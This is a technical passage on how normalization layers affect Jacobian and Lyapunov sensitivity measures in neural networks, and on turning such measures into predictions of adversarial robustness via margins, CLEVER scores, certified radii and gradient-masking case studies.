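Most large networks contain normalization layers, which rescale the numbers passing through them to keep training stable. The rescaling divides by a quantity computed from data, so it can enlarge or shrink a perturbation by almost any factor. Jacobians and Lyapunov exponents are usually still meaningful in such networks, with two exceptions. In batch normalization in training mode, the Jacobian of a single example omits part of the response. In layer normalization of a vector whose entries are all equal, the Jacobian is enormous or does not exist. Elsewhere the Jacobian is well defined, but values measured inside the network can depend on scales that do not affect its answers.

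### Batch normalization in training and in use

Batch normalization, common in image classifiers, treats each feature separately. In training, it subtracts the feature's mean over the current batch of $N$ examples and divides by the standard deviation $s$. Each normalized value $\hat x_i$ therefore depends on every example in the batch. Qi, Wang and Zhang (2023), in *Understanding Optimization of Deep Learning via Jacobian Matrix and Lipschitz Constant*, work out the derivatives, which simplify to

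$$\frac{\partial \hat x_i}{\partial x_i}=\frac1s\left(1-\frac{1+\hat x_i^2}{N}\right),\qquad \frac{\partial \hat x_i}{\partial x_k}=-\frac{1+\hat x_i\hat x_k}{sN}\quad (k\neq i).$$

A Jacobian computed for one example contains only the left-hand derivative. In a batch of two, batch normalization maps the smaller value to −1 and the larger to +1, so this derivative is exactly 0. The feature looks insensitive, even though an example's output jumps from −1 to +1 when its value overtakes the other.

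Larger batches reduce the problem but don't remove it. With 128 examples, the normalized output for a value at the batch mean has a derivative of $0.992/s$ with respect to that value and about $-0.008/s$ with respect to each of the other 127. If the feature shifts by the same amount in every image, the small terms together cancel the large one and the output does not change.

Programs often compute the gradients for a whole batch in one backward pass by summing the outputs of all the examples and differentiating the sum. This is valid only if the examples do not affect one another, but batch normalization in training mode makes each example's output depend on the others. Each feature's normalized values sum to zero across the batch, so if batch normalization is the last layer, this method returns a gradient of zero for every image.

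In use, the layer replaces the batch's mean and variance with averages stored during training, $m$ and $v$:

$$\mathrm{BN}(x)=\gamma\,\frac{x-m}{\sqrt{v+\varepsilon}}+\beta.$$

Here $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a learned scale and shift, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. All of these numbers are now fixed, so the layer multiplies a perturbation of the feature by the same slope, $\gamma/\sqrt{v+\varepsilon}$, for every input. The Jacobian is as well defined as in a network without normalization.

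The slope can still be large. If a feature barely varied in training, with a standard deviation of 0.01, then the slope is about 100 for $\gamma=1$, and a perturbation that reaches this feature grows about a hundredfold. A later section examines whether batch normalization makes trained networks easier to attack.

### Why layer normalization ignores scale

Transformers mostly use layer normalization or RMSNorm, which work on the $d$ features of a single token. Other examples play no part, and the computation is the same in training and in use. Layer normalization computes

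$$\mathrm{LN}(x)=\gamma\odot\frac{x-\mu}{s}+\beta,\qquad s=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{j}(x_j-\mu)^2+\varepsilon},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the token's features and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The quantity $s$ is the token's *spread*. RMSNorm leaves out the subtraction of the mean, so its $s$ is the root mean square of the features.

Suppose for now that $\varepsilon=0$. Multiplying a token by a positive number $a$ then multiplies the numerator and the spread equally, so $N(ax)=N(x)$ for either kind of layer. Buehlmaier (2026), in *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers*, derives two facts about the Jacobian from this identity. Differentiating both sides with respect to $x$ gives $a\,J(ax)=J(x)$. Differentiating with respect to $a$ and then setting $a=1$ gives the second fact:

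$$J(ax)=\frac{J(x)}{a},\qquad J(x)\,x=0.$$

Buehlmaier illustrates the invariance with the vectors (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30). With $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0$, the largest singular value of the layer's Jacobian is $1/s$:

| Input | Spread | Output | Largest singular value | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | 0.816 | (−1.22, 0, 1.22) | 1.22 | 0.20 |
| (10, 20, 30) | 8.16 | (−1.22, 0, 1.22) | 0.122 | −2.10 |
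| (100, 200, 300) | 81.6 | (−1.22, 0, 1.22) | 0.0122 | −4.40 |

The sign of the logarithm correctly shows that the layer expands perturbations of the first input and contracts those of the others, even though all three outputs are identical. Adding 0.1 to the middle entry of (1, 2, 3) moves the output by about 0.1, while adding 0.1 to the middle entry of (10, 20, 30) moves it by about 0.01, because 0.1 is a much smaller fraction of that vector's spread. If these vectors were the inputs to a whole network and the attacker had a fixed budget, (10, 20, 30) would be ten times harder to disturb than (1, 2, 3). The difference is misleading only when the vector's scale is arbitrary, as it often is inside a network.

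The equation $J(x)\,x=0$ means that scaling every entry by the same factor has no effect on the output. Adding a constant to every entry also leaves the output of layer normalization unchanged, whatever the value of $\varepsilon$. With three features, a small change then matters in only one direction, (1, −2, 1). A layer with 4,096 features still has 4,094 such directions, so losing two rarely affects the largest singular value.

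The lost directions affect the rest of the Lyapunov spectrum. Like the directions that a ReLU erases, they have exponents of minus infinity and have to be counted separately. A positive $\varepsilon$ makes the exponent for proportional stretching finite but uninformative, because its value mostly reflects a software setting. For (1, 2, 3), the layer multiplies a perturbation along the mean-subtracted input by $\varepsilon/s^3$, which has a logarithm of −10.9 for $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$ and −13.2 for $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$.

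### Tokens with almost no spread

A long vector can have a small spread. Buehlmaier's example is (100, 100, 100), which has none at all. The vectors $(100-t,\,100,\,100+t)$ approach it as $t$ shrinks, and the layer's largest singular value rises as follows:

| $t$ | With $\varepsilon=0$ | With $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| 0.1 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| 0.01 | 122 | 114 |
| 0.001 | 1,225 | 306 |
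| 0.0001 | 12,247 | 316 |
| 0 | undefined | 316 |

Without $\varepsilon$, the output is (−1.22, 0, 1.22) for every positive $t$ and (1.22, 0, −1.22) for every negative $t$. An arbitrarily small change in the input can therefore flip the output's sign, so the sensitivity at $t=0$ has no finite value.

A positive $\varepsilon$ removes the jump, because the spread can no longer fall below $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (Emadi, 2026) proves that the largest singular value is then at most $\gamma_{\max}/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\gamma_{\max}$ is the largest absolute entry of $\gamma$. For $\gamma=1$ and $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$, this bound is 316, and the layer reaches it when all entries of its input are equal.

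### Whether layer normalization is Lipschitz

Researchers appear to disagree about whether layer normalization has a finite Lipschitz constant. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, prove that it does, while Qi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *LipsFormer*, state that it does not, because the Jacobian grows without limit as the spread of its input goes to zero. Qi, Wang and colleagues attribute unstable training to this and replace the layer with CenterNorm, which subtracts the mean and multiplies by a constant close to 1 without dividing by the spread.

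They are describing different functions. Kim and colleagues include a positive $\varepsilon$ in the formula, and *LipsFormer* leaves it out. Three of the *LipsFormer* authors settle the question in *Understanding Optimization of Deep Learning*, where Qi and colleagues write that the version without $\varepsilon$ is not Lipschitz and that the version with it is, but with a very large constant. Restricting the inputs also works, since without $\varepsilon$ the problem arises only near zero spread:

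| $\varepsilon$ | Inputs allowed | Lipschitz? | Bound on the Euclidean constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any with nonzero spread | no | none |
| 0 | spread of at least $s_0$ | yes | $\gamma_{\max}/s_0$ |
| positive | all | yes | $\gamma_{\max}/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ |

The published constants still differ because the formulas follow different conventions for $\varepsilon$. For $\gamma=1$, 4,096 features and $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$, Emadi's formula gives 316 and the formula of Qi and colleagues gives about 20,000. Emadi's formula adds $\varepsilon$ to the variance, while Qi and colleagues add it to the squared length of the mean-subtracted vector, which is 4,096 times larger. Their $10^{-5}$ therefore has the same effect as $2.4\times10^{-9}$ in Emadi's formula.

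Kim and colleagues measure each change by its largest entry. Their bound, which they call loose, comes to 1.3 million. A general inequality between the two norms turns Emadi's result into a bound of about 20,000 in the norm Kim and colleagues use. Kim and colleagues also exclude vectors whose entries are all equal, arguing that the output there is just $\beta$ and the constant is therefore zero. But sensitivity depends on how the output changes around a point, and their own Jacobian formula is not zero at such vectors. Their final bound still holds because it is large enough to cover this case.

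The dispute matters little to someone measuring a network. Kim and colleagues stress that proving a function is Lipschitz does not show how large its constant is. Multiplying the cap of 316 across 24 normalization layers gives a bound of $10^{60}$, which is too large to rule anything out. The spreads that occur on real inputs are far more informative.

### Measurements on looped transformers

Buehlmaier measured how closely a complete transformer block follows the inverse-scale rule. The rule may not hold exactly because the block contains attention and a small feed-forward network, each with its own layer normalization, and an addition between them. The model is a *looped* transformer, which applies one block repeatedly. Each pass keeps a fraction of the previous state, called the *carry*, and adds the block's output, which is computed from that state and the original input.

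Buehlmaier started from a state that further passes leave unchanged, shrank the vectors entering the block by factors down to 0.003, and computed the largest singular value of the block's Jacobian each time. That value ranged from 0.24 to 981, a 4,000-fold difference. Its product with the smallest spread of any token stayed between 2.2 and 4.2, so nearly all the variation in sensitivity came from the spread.

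Normalization treats each token separately, so a single token with almost no spread can make the whole block extremely sensitive while the overall length of the state looks normal. Buehlmaier therefore recommends monitoring the smallest spread of any token at the inputs to the normalization layers.

Such states may not arise in practice. When Buehlmaier shrank only the state and left the original input at its natural size, the spread never fell below about 0.8 and the sensitivity levelled off near 4. A state built to cancel the input produced a sensitivity of about 38,000, but Buehlmaier has no evidence that training leads towards states with a tiny spread. The experiment used random weights, 32 features and 16 tokens. It did not cover RMSNorm or blocks that normalize after the addition.

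High sensitivity at one step also may not last. Perturbations introduced at the shrunken states grew by up to 147 times over the next eight passes, but every perturbed state that Buehlmaier tested eventually returned to the original resting point. Normalization bounds the block's output, which keeps the whole state bounded when the carry is below 1, but doesn't guarantee that the state settles. Depending on the carry, the states of one or two of ten random networks were still wandering within a bounded region after 20,000 passes. Chaos as defined earlier requires both bounded states and growing perturbations, so normalization does not rule it out.

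### Scale choices inside the network

Many networks allow changes of scale that leave every answer the same. Take two consecutive layers with a ReLU between them. For any positive $c$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz)=c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, so one can multiply the weights and biases of the earlier layer by $c$ and divide the weights of the later one by $c$:

$$\frac{W_2}{c}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(c\,W_1x+c\,b_1\big)=W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x+b_1).$$

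Suppose the earlier layer stretches perturbations by at most 2 and the later one by at most 3, and let $c=100$. Scaling the earlier layer by $c$ raises its exponent from 0.69 to 5.30, and scaling the later one by $1/c$ lowers its exponent from 1.10 to −3.51. A plot of exponents against depth would show strong expansion followed by strong contraction, although the network behaves exactly as before. The end-to-end Jacobian does not change, because the two factors cancel in the product.

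The sum of the two layer exponents also stays at 1.79. This kind of rescaling therefore does not change an average over all the layers, although that average still overstates growth when the layers' stretched directions do not line up. Rescaling can change measures that single out some of the layers, such as the largest exponent of any layer, the average after discarding the first five layers, and the depth at which growth begins.

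Normalization also allows weights to be rescaled without a compensating change in the next layer. If a weight matrix feeds directly into a layer normalization, multiplying the matrix and its bias by 10 affects the output only through $\varepsilon$. The norm of the matrix becomes ten times larger and the Jacobian of the normalization ten times smaller. A product of weight norms that leaves out the normalization layers can therefore take any value for the same function. Including them through the cap $\gamma_{\max}/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ does not help, because the cap does not change as the weight norm grows.

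### Normalization before or after the addition

A transformer block adds a correction $F$ to the residual stream, the running sum of vectors that the layers read from and write to. *Pre-normalization* applies the normalization $N$ to the input of $F$ only, and *post-normalization* applies it to the sum:

$$\text{pre:}\quad x_{\ell+1}=x_\ell+F(N(x_\ell)),\qquad J_\ell=I+J_F\,J_N(x_\ell);$$

$$\text{post:}\quad x_{\ell+1}=N(y_\ell),\quad y_\ell=x_\ell+F(x_\ell),\qquad J_\ell=J_N(y_\ell)\,(I+J_F).$$

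With pre-normalization, the identity matrix $I$ carries a perturbation past the block unchanged, and the correction added to it shrinks as the stream's spread grows. If $J_F$ stretches by 2 and the stream has a spread of 1, the correction contributes up to 2. If the stream has a spread of 50 at a later block, the same $J_F$ contributes at most 0.04. The later block then has an exponent close to zero, even if it affects the answer just as much.

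Pre-normalized models usually apply one last normalization before computing the scores, so the measured amplification depends greatly on whether it includes this step. Suppose the spread of the activations grows from 1 to 50 across the network and a perturbation grows tenfold. The amplification factor is 10 just before the final normalization. That normalization then divides by 50, so the perturbation that reaches the output layer is at most a fifth of its original size.

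Pre-normalization with layer normalization also produces an exponent of exactly zero that is unrelated to the edge of chaos. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of each token's features, so adding the same number to all of them does not change any block's output. In Buehlmaier's looped model, each pass multiplies such a shift by the carry, and the Jacobian accordingly had 16 eigenvalues equal to the carry to within a millionth, one for each token. The carry is 1 in an ordinary residual stream, so the shift stays the same size until the final normalization removes it. This argument does not apply to RMSNorm, which does not subtract the mean.

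With post-normalization, every block resets the scale, so exponents at different depths are easier to compare. But every block's Jacobian contains $J_N$ as a factor, so no perturbation has an unmodified path through the network. Emadi points out that when $\gamma_{\max}/s$ stays below 1 by at least a fixed amount for every token and layer, the product of the normalization Jacobians shrinks exponentially with depth. The full Jacobian has other terms, which may not shrink this way.

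The identity term in pre-normalization doesn't always keep a perturbation from shrinking, because the other terms can cancel it. In Emadi's one-dimensional example, layers multiply a perturbation alternately by $1+a$ and $1-a$. With $a=0.5$, only $0.75^{10}$, or 5.6%, of the perturbation remains after 20 layers.

Emadi also trained language models with 774 million parameters for 2,000 steps, using three random seeds for each arrangement. All three pre-normalized models learned, while two of the three post-normalized ones stalled. In the stalled models, the gradients for the weights of the first 34 blocks were at most $7\times10^{-6}$, compared with 0.04 in the last of the 36 blocks. These small gradients are consistent with changes to early layers barely reaching the output, but they are derivatives with respect to weights, not inputs, and Emadi did not measure the factors $\gamma_{\max}/s$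 that would show whether normalization was responsible.

### End-to-end, relative and angular measures

The three main ways to avoid depending on arbitrary scales are to measure from the input to the final scores, to divide each perturbation by the length of the state it disturbs, and to measure the angle by which the state turns. The results can differ widely. In a small example, ten identical layers each multiply the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 2, and the input is (1, 0).

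| Measure | Largest growth per layer | Over ten layers |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the perturbation | 3 | 59,049 |
| Length relative to the state | 1 | 1 |
| Angle | 2/3 | 0.017 |

The state itself becomes 59,049 times longer, so even the fastest-growing perturbation grows only by the same factor. That perturbation points along the state, so it doesn't change the state's direction. A perturbation in the second coordinate turns the state, but by a smaller angle at each successive layer. If a normalization layer then rescales the state to length 1, the largest singular value of the end-to-end Jacobian is 0.017, the same as the angular measure. If the scores instead depend directly on the state's length, they grow by the same factor of 59,049 as the perturbation, and one has to compare the growth with the margin.

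Measuring sensitivity end to end, from pixels to scores, remains the best choice for predicting attacks on image classifiers, because all the internal scales, including those of the normalization layers, cancel without special treatment.

The embeddings in a language model usually have no fixed scale. Suppose we take a pre-normalized model with a separate output layer and multiply all its embeddings by 10, along with the output weights and biases of every block's correction. The stream becomes ten times longer throughout, but the normalizations remove the factor, so the answers stay the same apart from the effect of $\varepsilon$. The Jacobian from the embeddings to the scores, however, becomes ten times smaller. Comparing two models by this Jacobian therefore makes sense only if we measure perturbations in a unit tied to the embeddings, such as a fraction of their length.

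*Relative measurement* does this at any point in the network. For a map from a state $h$ to a state $h'$ with Jacobian $J$, the largest relative growth is $|h|\,\sigma_1(J)/|h'|$. In one network Buehlmaier measured, the resting state became longer as the carry rose from 0.3 to 0.95, and the block's largest singular value fell from 1.63 to 0.12. By the singular value alone, the block would seem to have become about 14 times less sensitive, but the relative growth from the state to the block's output stayed between 2.3 and 2.8.

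For text, it is safer to divide each token's perturbation by the length of that token's own vector, because the length over the whole sequence can be large even when one token's vector is very short. Emadi similarly measures the change in the worst-affected token instead of combining the changes across all tokens. For 1,000 tokens, these two measures can differ by a factor of up to 32.

*Angular measurement* also discards the part of a perturbation that only lengthens or shortens the state. It uses the singular values of

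$$A=\frac{|h|}{|h'|}\,P_{h'}\,J\,P_h,\qquad P_h=I-\frac{hh^{\top}}{|h|^2},$$

where $P_h$ removes the component along $h$. With layer normalization, one first subtracts the mean from the states and the perturbations. The result is complete just before a final normalization, which ignores length anyway. In the middle of a residual stream, length still matters, because it determines how much later corrections can turn the state. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns a state of length 10 by 5.7 degrees, but a state of length 20 by only 2.9.

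Tomihari and Karakida (*Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*, 2025) studied networks that control the length of each token, or parts of it, in this way. Their models apply the same attention layer repeatedly and normalize after every update. They proved a bound on the Jacobian's largest singular value that is inversely proportional to the smallest token length before normalization. In models trained on Sudoku puzzles, normalization lowered the largest Lyapunov exponent towards zero, and the most accurate models had a slightly positive one, around 0.1. The exponent may fall partly because normalization removes any growth that the perturbation shares with the state, as in the ten-layer example. Their networks had no feed-forward blocks or masking, so these values may not apply to ordinary language models.

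It is easy to test whether a measure depends on arbitrary scales by rescaling a network in a way that leaves its outputs unchanged, then measuring again. In a ReLU network, this can be done by multiplying one layer's weights and biases by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10. In a pre-normalized transformer, it can be done by multiplying the embeddings and the output of every block by 10, since the normalization layers cancel the change. If the measure changes, a difference between two networks may reflect only the scale of their internal values.

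## Turning a sensitivity measure into a testable prediction

An attack on a classifier succeeds when it closes the gap between the highest class score and another class's score. Jacobians and Lyapunov exponents give only the rate at which a perturbation can close this gap, so predicting how large a perturbation is needed also requires the size of the gap.

### The margin-to-gradient ratio

Suppose a network chooses class $c$ for the input $x$, and let $g_j(x)=f_c(x)-f_j(x)$ be its lead over a rival class $j$. The smallest of these leads is the margin. A small perturbation $\delta$ changes the lead to approximately

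$$g_j(x+\delta)\approx g_j(x)+\nabla g_j(x)\cdot\delta .$$

If the attacker measures length by the Euclidean norm, the best direction is straight against the gradient. The lead then falls by the length of the gradient for every unit of distance, and reaches zero at about

$$r_j=\frac{g_j(x)}{\|\nabla g_j(x)\|_*}.$$

The *predicted radius* is the smallest $r_j$ over all rivals, and it predicts the size of the smallest successful perturbation. The *dual norm* $\|\cdot\|_*$ of the lead's gradient is the fastest rate at which a perturbation of length 1 can change the lead. The Euclidean norm is its own dual. If the budget limits the largest change to any pixel, the attacker can move every pixel by the full amount, so the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

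Choosing the wrong dual norm can change the prediction by a factor of about 55 for an image with 3,072 pixel values. Suppose two gradients both have Euclidean length 10, but one is spread evenly over all the values and the other is concentrated in a single value. The absolute values sum to 554 for the first gradient and 10 for the second. With a lead of 0.5, the predicted Euclidean radius is 0.05 in both cases, but the predicted per-pixel radius is 0.0009 for the first and 0.05 for the second.

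Now compare two models on the same image, using Euclidean length:

| | Margin | Gradient norm | Predicted radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.5 | 10 | 0.05 |
| Model B | 8 | 40 | 0.2 |

Model B is four times as sensitive as model A, but its margin is 16 times as large, so an attacker needs a perturbation four times as large. Ranking the two by sensitivity would wrongly predict that B is more fragile.

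A lower-ranked class is sometimes easier to reach than the runner-up. If "dog" trails the predicted class by 2 with a gradient norm of 10, and "fox" trails by 3 with a gradient norm of 30, the radii are 0.2 and 0.1, so "fox" is easier to reach. In a ten-class network, finding the smallest radius takes nine backward passes, one for each rival class.

The gradient of the lead is the difference between two rows of the input-output Jacobian, so its Euclidean length is at most $\sqrt2\,\sigma_1$. Dividing the margin by $\sqrt2\,\sigma_1$ therefore gives a radius no larger than the predicted one, and possibly much smaller if the top singular direction raises both scores together.

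### Why an exponent alone is not enough

Take a ReLU network with 50 layers and no biases, and multiply all its weights by 1.1. Each layer now passes on a vector 1.1 times as long as before, on top of the lengthening from earlier layers, so the final scores grow by a factor of $1.1^{50}\approx117$. The largest singular value grows by the same factor, and the finite-time exponent rises by $\ln 1.1\approx0.095$ at every input. As in the earlier example of scores multiplied by ten, no answer changes on clean or attacked inputs. Here is what happens to model A's margin and gradient norm if it is such a network:

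| Weights multiplied by | Change in exponent | Margin | Gradient norm | Predicted radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.105 | 0.0026 | 0.052 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.05 |
| 1.1 | +0.095 | 58.7 | 1,174 | 0.05 |

If the original exponent is zero, the first version contracts perturbations and the third expands them, yet all three are the same classifier, so no threshold on the exponent can separate robust networks from fragile ones. Unlike the layerwise rescaling discussed earlier, this change also affects the end-to-end Jacobian, so measuring from pixels to scores does not remove the problem. The example omits biases for simplicity. In a network that has them, one would multiply the biases of layer $\ell$ by $1.1^\ell$.

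The rescaling can even make the network look more robust under a poorly chosen attack. Many attacks follow the gradient of the training loss, which depends on the probabilities computed from the scores. An input that had a margin of 1 now has a margin of 117, which gives the rival class a probability of about $10^{-51}$. That is too small for 32-bit arithmetic, so the gradient rounds to exactly zero and gives the attack no direction in which to change the input. An attack that targets the scores directly works as well as before.

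### When the linear estimate fails

The predicted radius assumes that the gradient at the input stays the same all the way to the decision boundary. In a ReLU network, this is exactly true until the perturbation switches some unit on or off. Suppose model A's margin falls at a rate of 10 per unit of distance over the first 0.01 of the path and at 100 after that. The margin is 0.4 where the slope changes and reaches zero at a distance of 0.014, instead of the predicted 0.05. The predicted radius can also be too small, if the slope is steep at the input and flattens soon after.

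For smooth activation functions, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, derive a safe distance that allows for curvature. Let $m$ be the lead, $b$ the Euclidean norm of its gradient, and $a$ the fastest rate at which that gradient can change nearby (the largest norm of the matrix of second derivatives). The lead at distance $r$ is then at least $m-br-\tfrac12ar^2$, which stays positive as long as

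$$r<\frac{-b+\sqrt{b^2+2am}}{a}.$$

For model A with $a=1{,}000$, this gives 0.023, less than half the linear estimate. If the gradient at the input were zero, the linear estimate would be infinite, but the formula would give 0.032.

One can easily check the linear estimate on a real network by moving the input by the predicted distance and computing the new margin. If the margin is still well above zero, one can recompute the gradient at the new point and take another step. But repeating these steps amounts to running an attack, so the result no longer independently predicts whether such an attack will succeed.

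### From an estimate to a guarantee

To rule out surprises along the way, replace the gradient norm at the input with the largest one anywhere nearby. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, note that on a convex region, such as a ball, the largest gradient norm of a function with a single output is exactly its Lipschitz constant. Let $L_j$ be this constant for the lead over class $j$, within a ball of radius $R$ around the input. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, prove that no perturbation shorter than

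$$\min\left(R,\ \min_{j}\frac{g_j(x)}{L_j}\right)$$

can change the answer. The lead cannot fall faster than $L_j$ per unit of distance, so it stays positive until the perturbation has covered $g_j/L_j$. The limit $R$ is there because nothing is known about the gradient outside the ball. If model B's gradient norm is 40 at the image but reaches 100 somewhere in the ball, the guarantee shrinks from 0.2 to 0.08. A larger ball can only raise $L_j$.

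Finding a good upper bound on $L_j$ for an ordinary network is hard, and multiplying the layer norms gives a bound far too large to be useful. Designing a network whose constant is known in advance is more practical. An orthogonal weight matrix preserves the length of every perturbation, so a chain of such matrices and suitable activation functions has a constant of at most 1 at any depth. Training then has to produce large margins without large weights.

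*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares such a network with an ordinary one, ResNet-56, on a single image. ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of about 0.07 is enough to remove it. The other network has a guaranteed radius of 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of about 0.34. Its nearest adversarial example is at least three times as far away as ResNet-56's, even though its margin is 30 times smaller.

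By 2026, networks of this kind had reached useful accuracy on small images. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained versions with up to two billion parameters. The table gives their best results on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). *Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a guarantee at the given radius. The last column shows how far each pixel value could move, on a scale of 0 to 255, if the perturbation were spread evenly.

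| Dataset | Euclidean radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Change per pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 (0.14) | 92.7% | 81.7% | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 (0.42) | 92.7% | 55.8% | 1.95 |
| ImageNet | 36/255 (0.14) | 57.0% | 41.2% | 0.09 |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | 0.66 |

These are small perturbations, and on ImageNet, networks with guarantees are much less accurate on unperturbed images. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with guarantees at comparable radii, because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over unrestricted inputs. The best CIFAR-10 result they report without guarantees is 74% robust accuracy, from *adversarial training*, in which the network learns from attacked images. This result isn't directly comparable with the table because it uses a limit on the change to each pixel.

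A guarantee can also be wrong because the program that computes it has an error. For example, stopping power iteration too early gives a Lipschitz constant that is too small, and so a certified radius that is too large. Brau and colleagues describe a demonstration in which a flawed program certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that distance succeeded more often than would be possible if the certificates were correct.

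A small guaranteed radius also does not show that a network is fragile, so if two networks have guaranteed radii of 0.001 and 0.002, either could be the more fragile one.

### CLEVER and Goodfellow's objection

The CLEVER score of Weng and colleagues is an attempt to estimate the guaranteed radius for ordinary networks. It replaces the unknown constant $L_j$ with a statistical estimate:

1. Draw 1,024 random points from a ball around the image and compute the gradient norm of the lead at each.
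2. Keep the largest value, and repeat the process until there are 500 such maxima.
3. Fit a distribution with a finite upper end to the maxima, and take that end as the estimate of $L_j$.
4. Divide the lead at the image by this estimate.

The third step relies on extreme value theory, which describes how the maxima of large random samples behave. In tests on ImageNet, Weng and colleagues compared the score with the smallest Euclidean perturbation found by the Carlini–Wagner attack, which works on the network's class scores instead of the training loss. The score exceeded the attack's result on at most 4% of images for two of the three networks, and on 15–25% for Inception-v3, depending on the target class. In each of these cases the score was wrong as a lower limit, because an adversarial example existed within the supposedly safe distance, though Weng and colleagues found the differences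 fairly small.

The sampling is weak because nearly all the points it tests are about 5 away from the image, while the attack found adversarial examples at average distances below 1. The tests sample uniformly from a ball of radius 5, and in a space of 150,528 pixel values, almost all of a ball's volume is near its surface.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, raised a more general objection. Suppose a staircase function in front of a fragile network rounds every pixel value to one of 255 levels. An attacker can still fool the network by moving pixels from one level to another. But the staircase is flat almost everywhere, so every sampled gradient is zero and CLEVER gives the highest possible score.

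A staircase has no finite Lipschitz constant, which puts it outside CLEVER's stated scope, so Goodfellow replaced the jumps with narrow ramps. If the ramps take up a fifth of each step, their slope is 5. As the ramps narrow, the true Lipschitz constant grows without limit while the chance of sampling a nonzero gradient goes to zero. Goodfellow concluded that an estimate of a bound, such as CLEVER's, is not itself a bound.

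This is an example of *gradient masking*, in which adversarial examples exist but the gradients are useless for finding them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found that seven defences presented at ICLR 2018 relied on it. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree and looks for a metric that would reveal it without a specially designed attack. Masking affects Jacobians and Lyapunov exponents as well as CLEVER, because all three are computed from derivatives. With the staircase in place, the Lyapunov exponent is minus infinity at almost every input.

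Weng and colleagues replied that whoever evaluates a network normally knows how it works. Their method runs the staircase as usual but skips it when computing gradients, since its output is almost the same as its input. They tested this on a 121-layer network with two operations that mask gradients, reducing the colour depth to three bits and compressing the image as a JPEG. The average score for the runner-up class was 0.142 without either operation, 0.102 with reduced colour depth and 0.115 with JPEG compression, so the masking no longer raised the score.

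This answers the staircase example, but Goodfellow had already accepted that a user who knows about the masking layer can remove it. Masking that nobody knows about remains a problem. It can occur, for instance, when a unit saturates and its gradient rounds to zero. Computing CLEVER from the class scores avoids saturation in the final probabilities, but units inside the network can still saturate. A good CLEVER score could therefore mean either that the network is robust or that its gradients are uninformative.

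### Stability without robustness in neural ODEs

Ideas about stability apply naturally to neural ODEs, in which depth is a continuous variable. In *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020) designed a block whose weights satisfy a symmetry condition and proved that it is Lyapunov stable, meaning that sufficiently close starting points stay close at all later times. They replaced the first layer of a small residual network with this block and trained the network on CIFAR-10 without attacked images. For comparison, they trained a similar residual network with TRADES, a form of adversarial training.

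They first used projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small steps along the gradient of the loss while staying within the budget. They then tried the Carlini–Wagner attack and SPSA, which needs no gradients because it estimates slopes by comparing outputs at randomly perturbed inputs. The percentages are shares of correct answers:

| Attack | Network with stable block | Adversarially trained network |
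|---|---|---|
| None | 91.57% | 76.29% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 62.35% | 45.24% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 55.43% | 44.70% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0% | 39.77% |
| SPSA | 11.68% | 65.97% |

Under PGD, the stable network seemed to beat adversarial training without losing ordinary accuracy. But the other two attacks showed that it had almost no robustness. SPSA uses less information than PGD and should normally do worse, as it did against the adversarially trained network. When SPSA does much better, the gradients are probably misleading.

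Huang and colleagues traced the problem to the differential equation solver, which adjusts its step sizes to the input and so disturbs the gradients. With a larger base network, the stable block had 71.2% accuracy under 20-step PGD with adaptive steps and 0% with fixed steps. Neural ODEs without the symmetry condition also fell, from 42.7% with adaptive steps to 0% with fixed steps. The solver comparison alone is not conclusive, because large fixed steps can amplify perturbations that the exact equation would not. The two attacks on the original network, which left its adaptive solver unchanged, are stronger evidence.

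The stability proof does not guarantee robustness. It covers only one block, and the ordinary layers after that block can amplify whatever perturbation remains. It also establishes only that perturbations below some size are harmless, without relating that size to the margin or the attacker's budget.

A second case took longer to resolve. Kang, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*, placed a neural ODE between a network's feature extractor and its final layer. They trained it so that the features lie near stable resting points, to which nearby states return. Adding this layer to a network trained with TRADES raised the reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 53.69% to 57.76%. Their evaluation included images perturbed by attacking the original network, a standard way around masked gradients.

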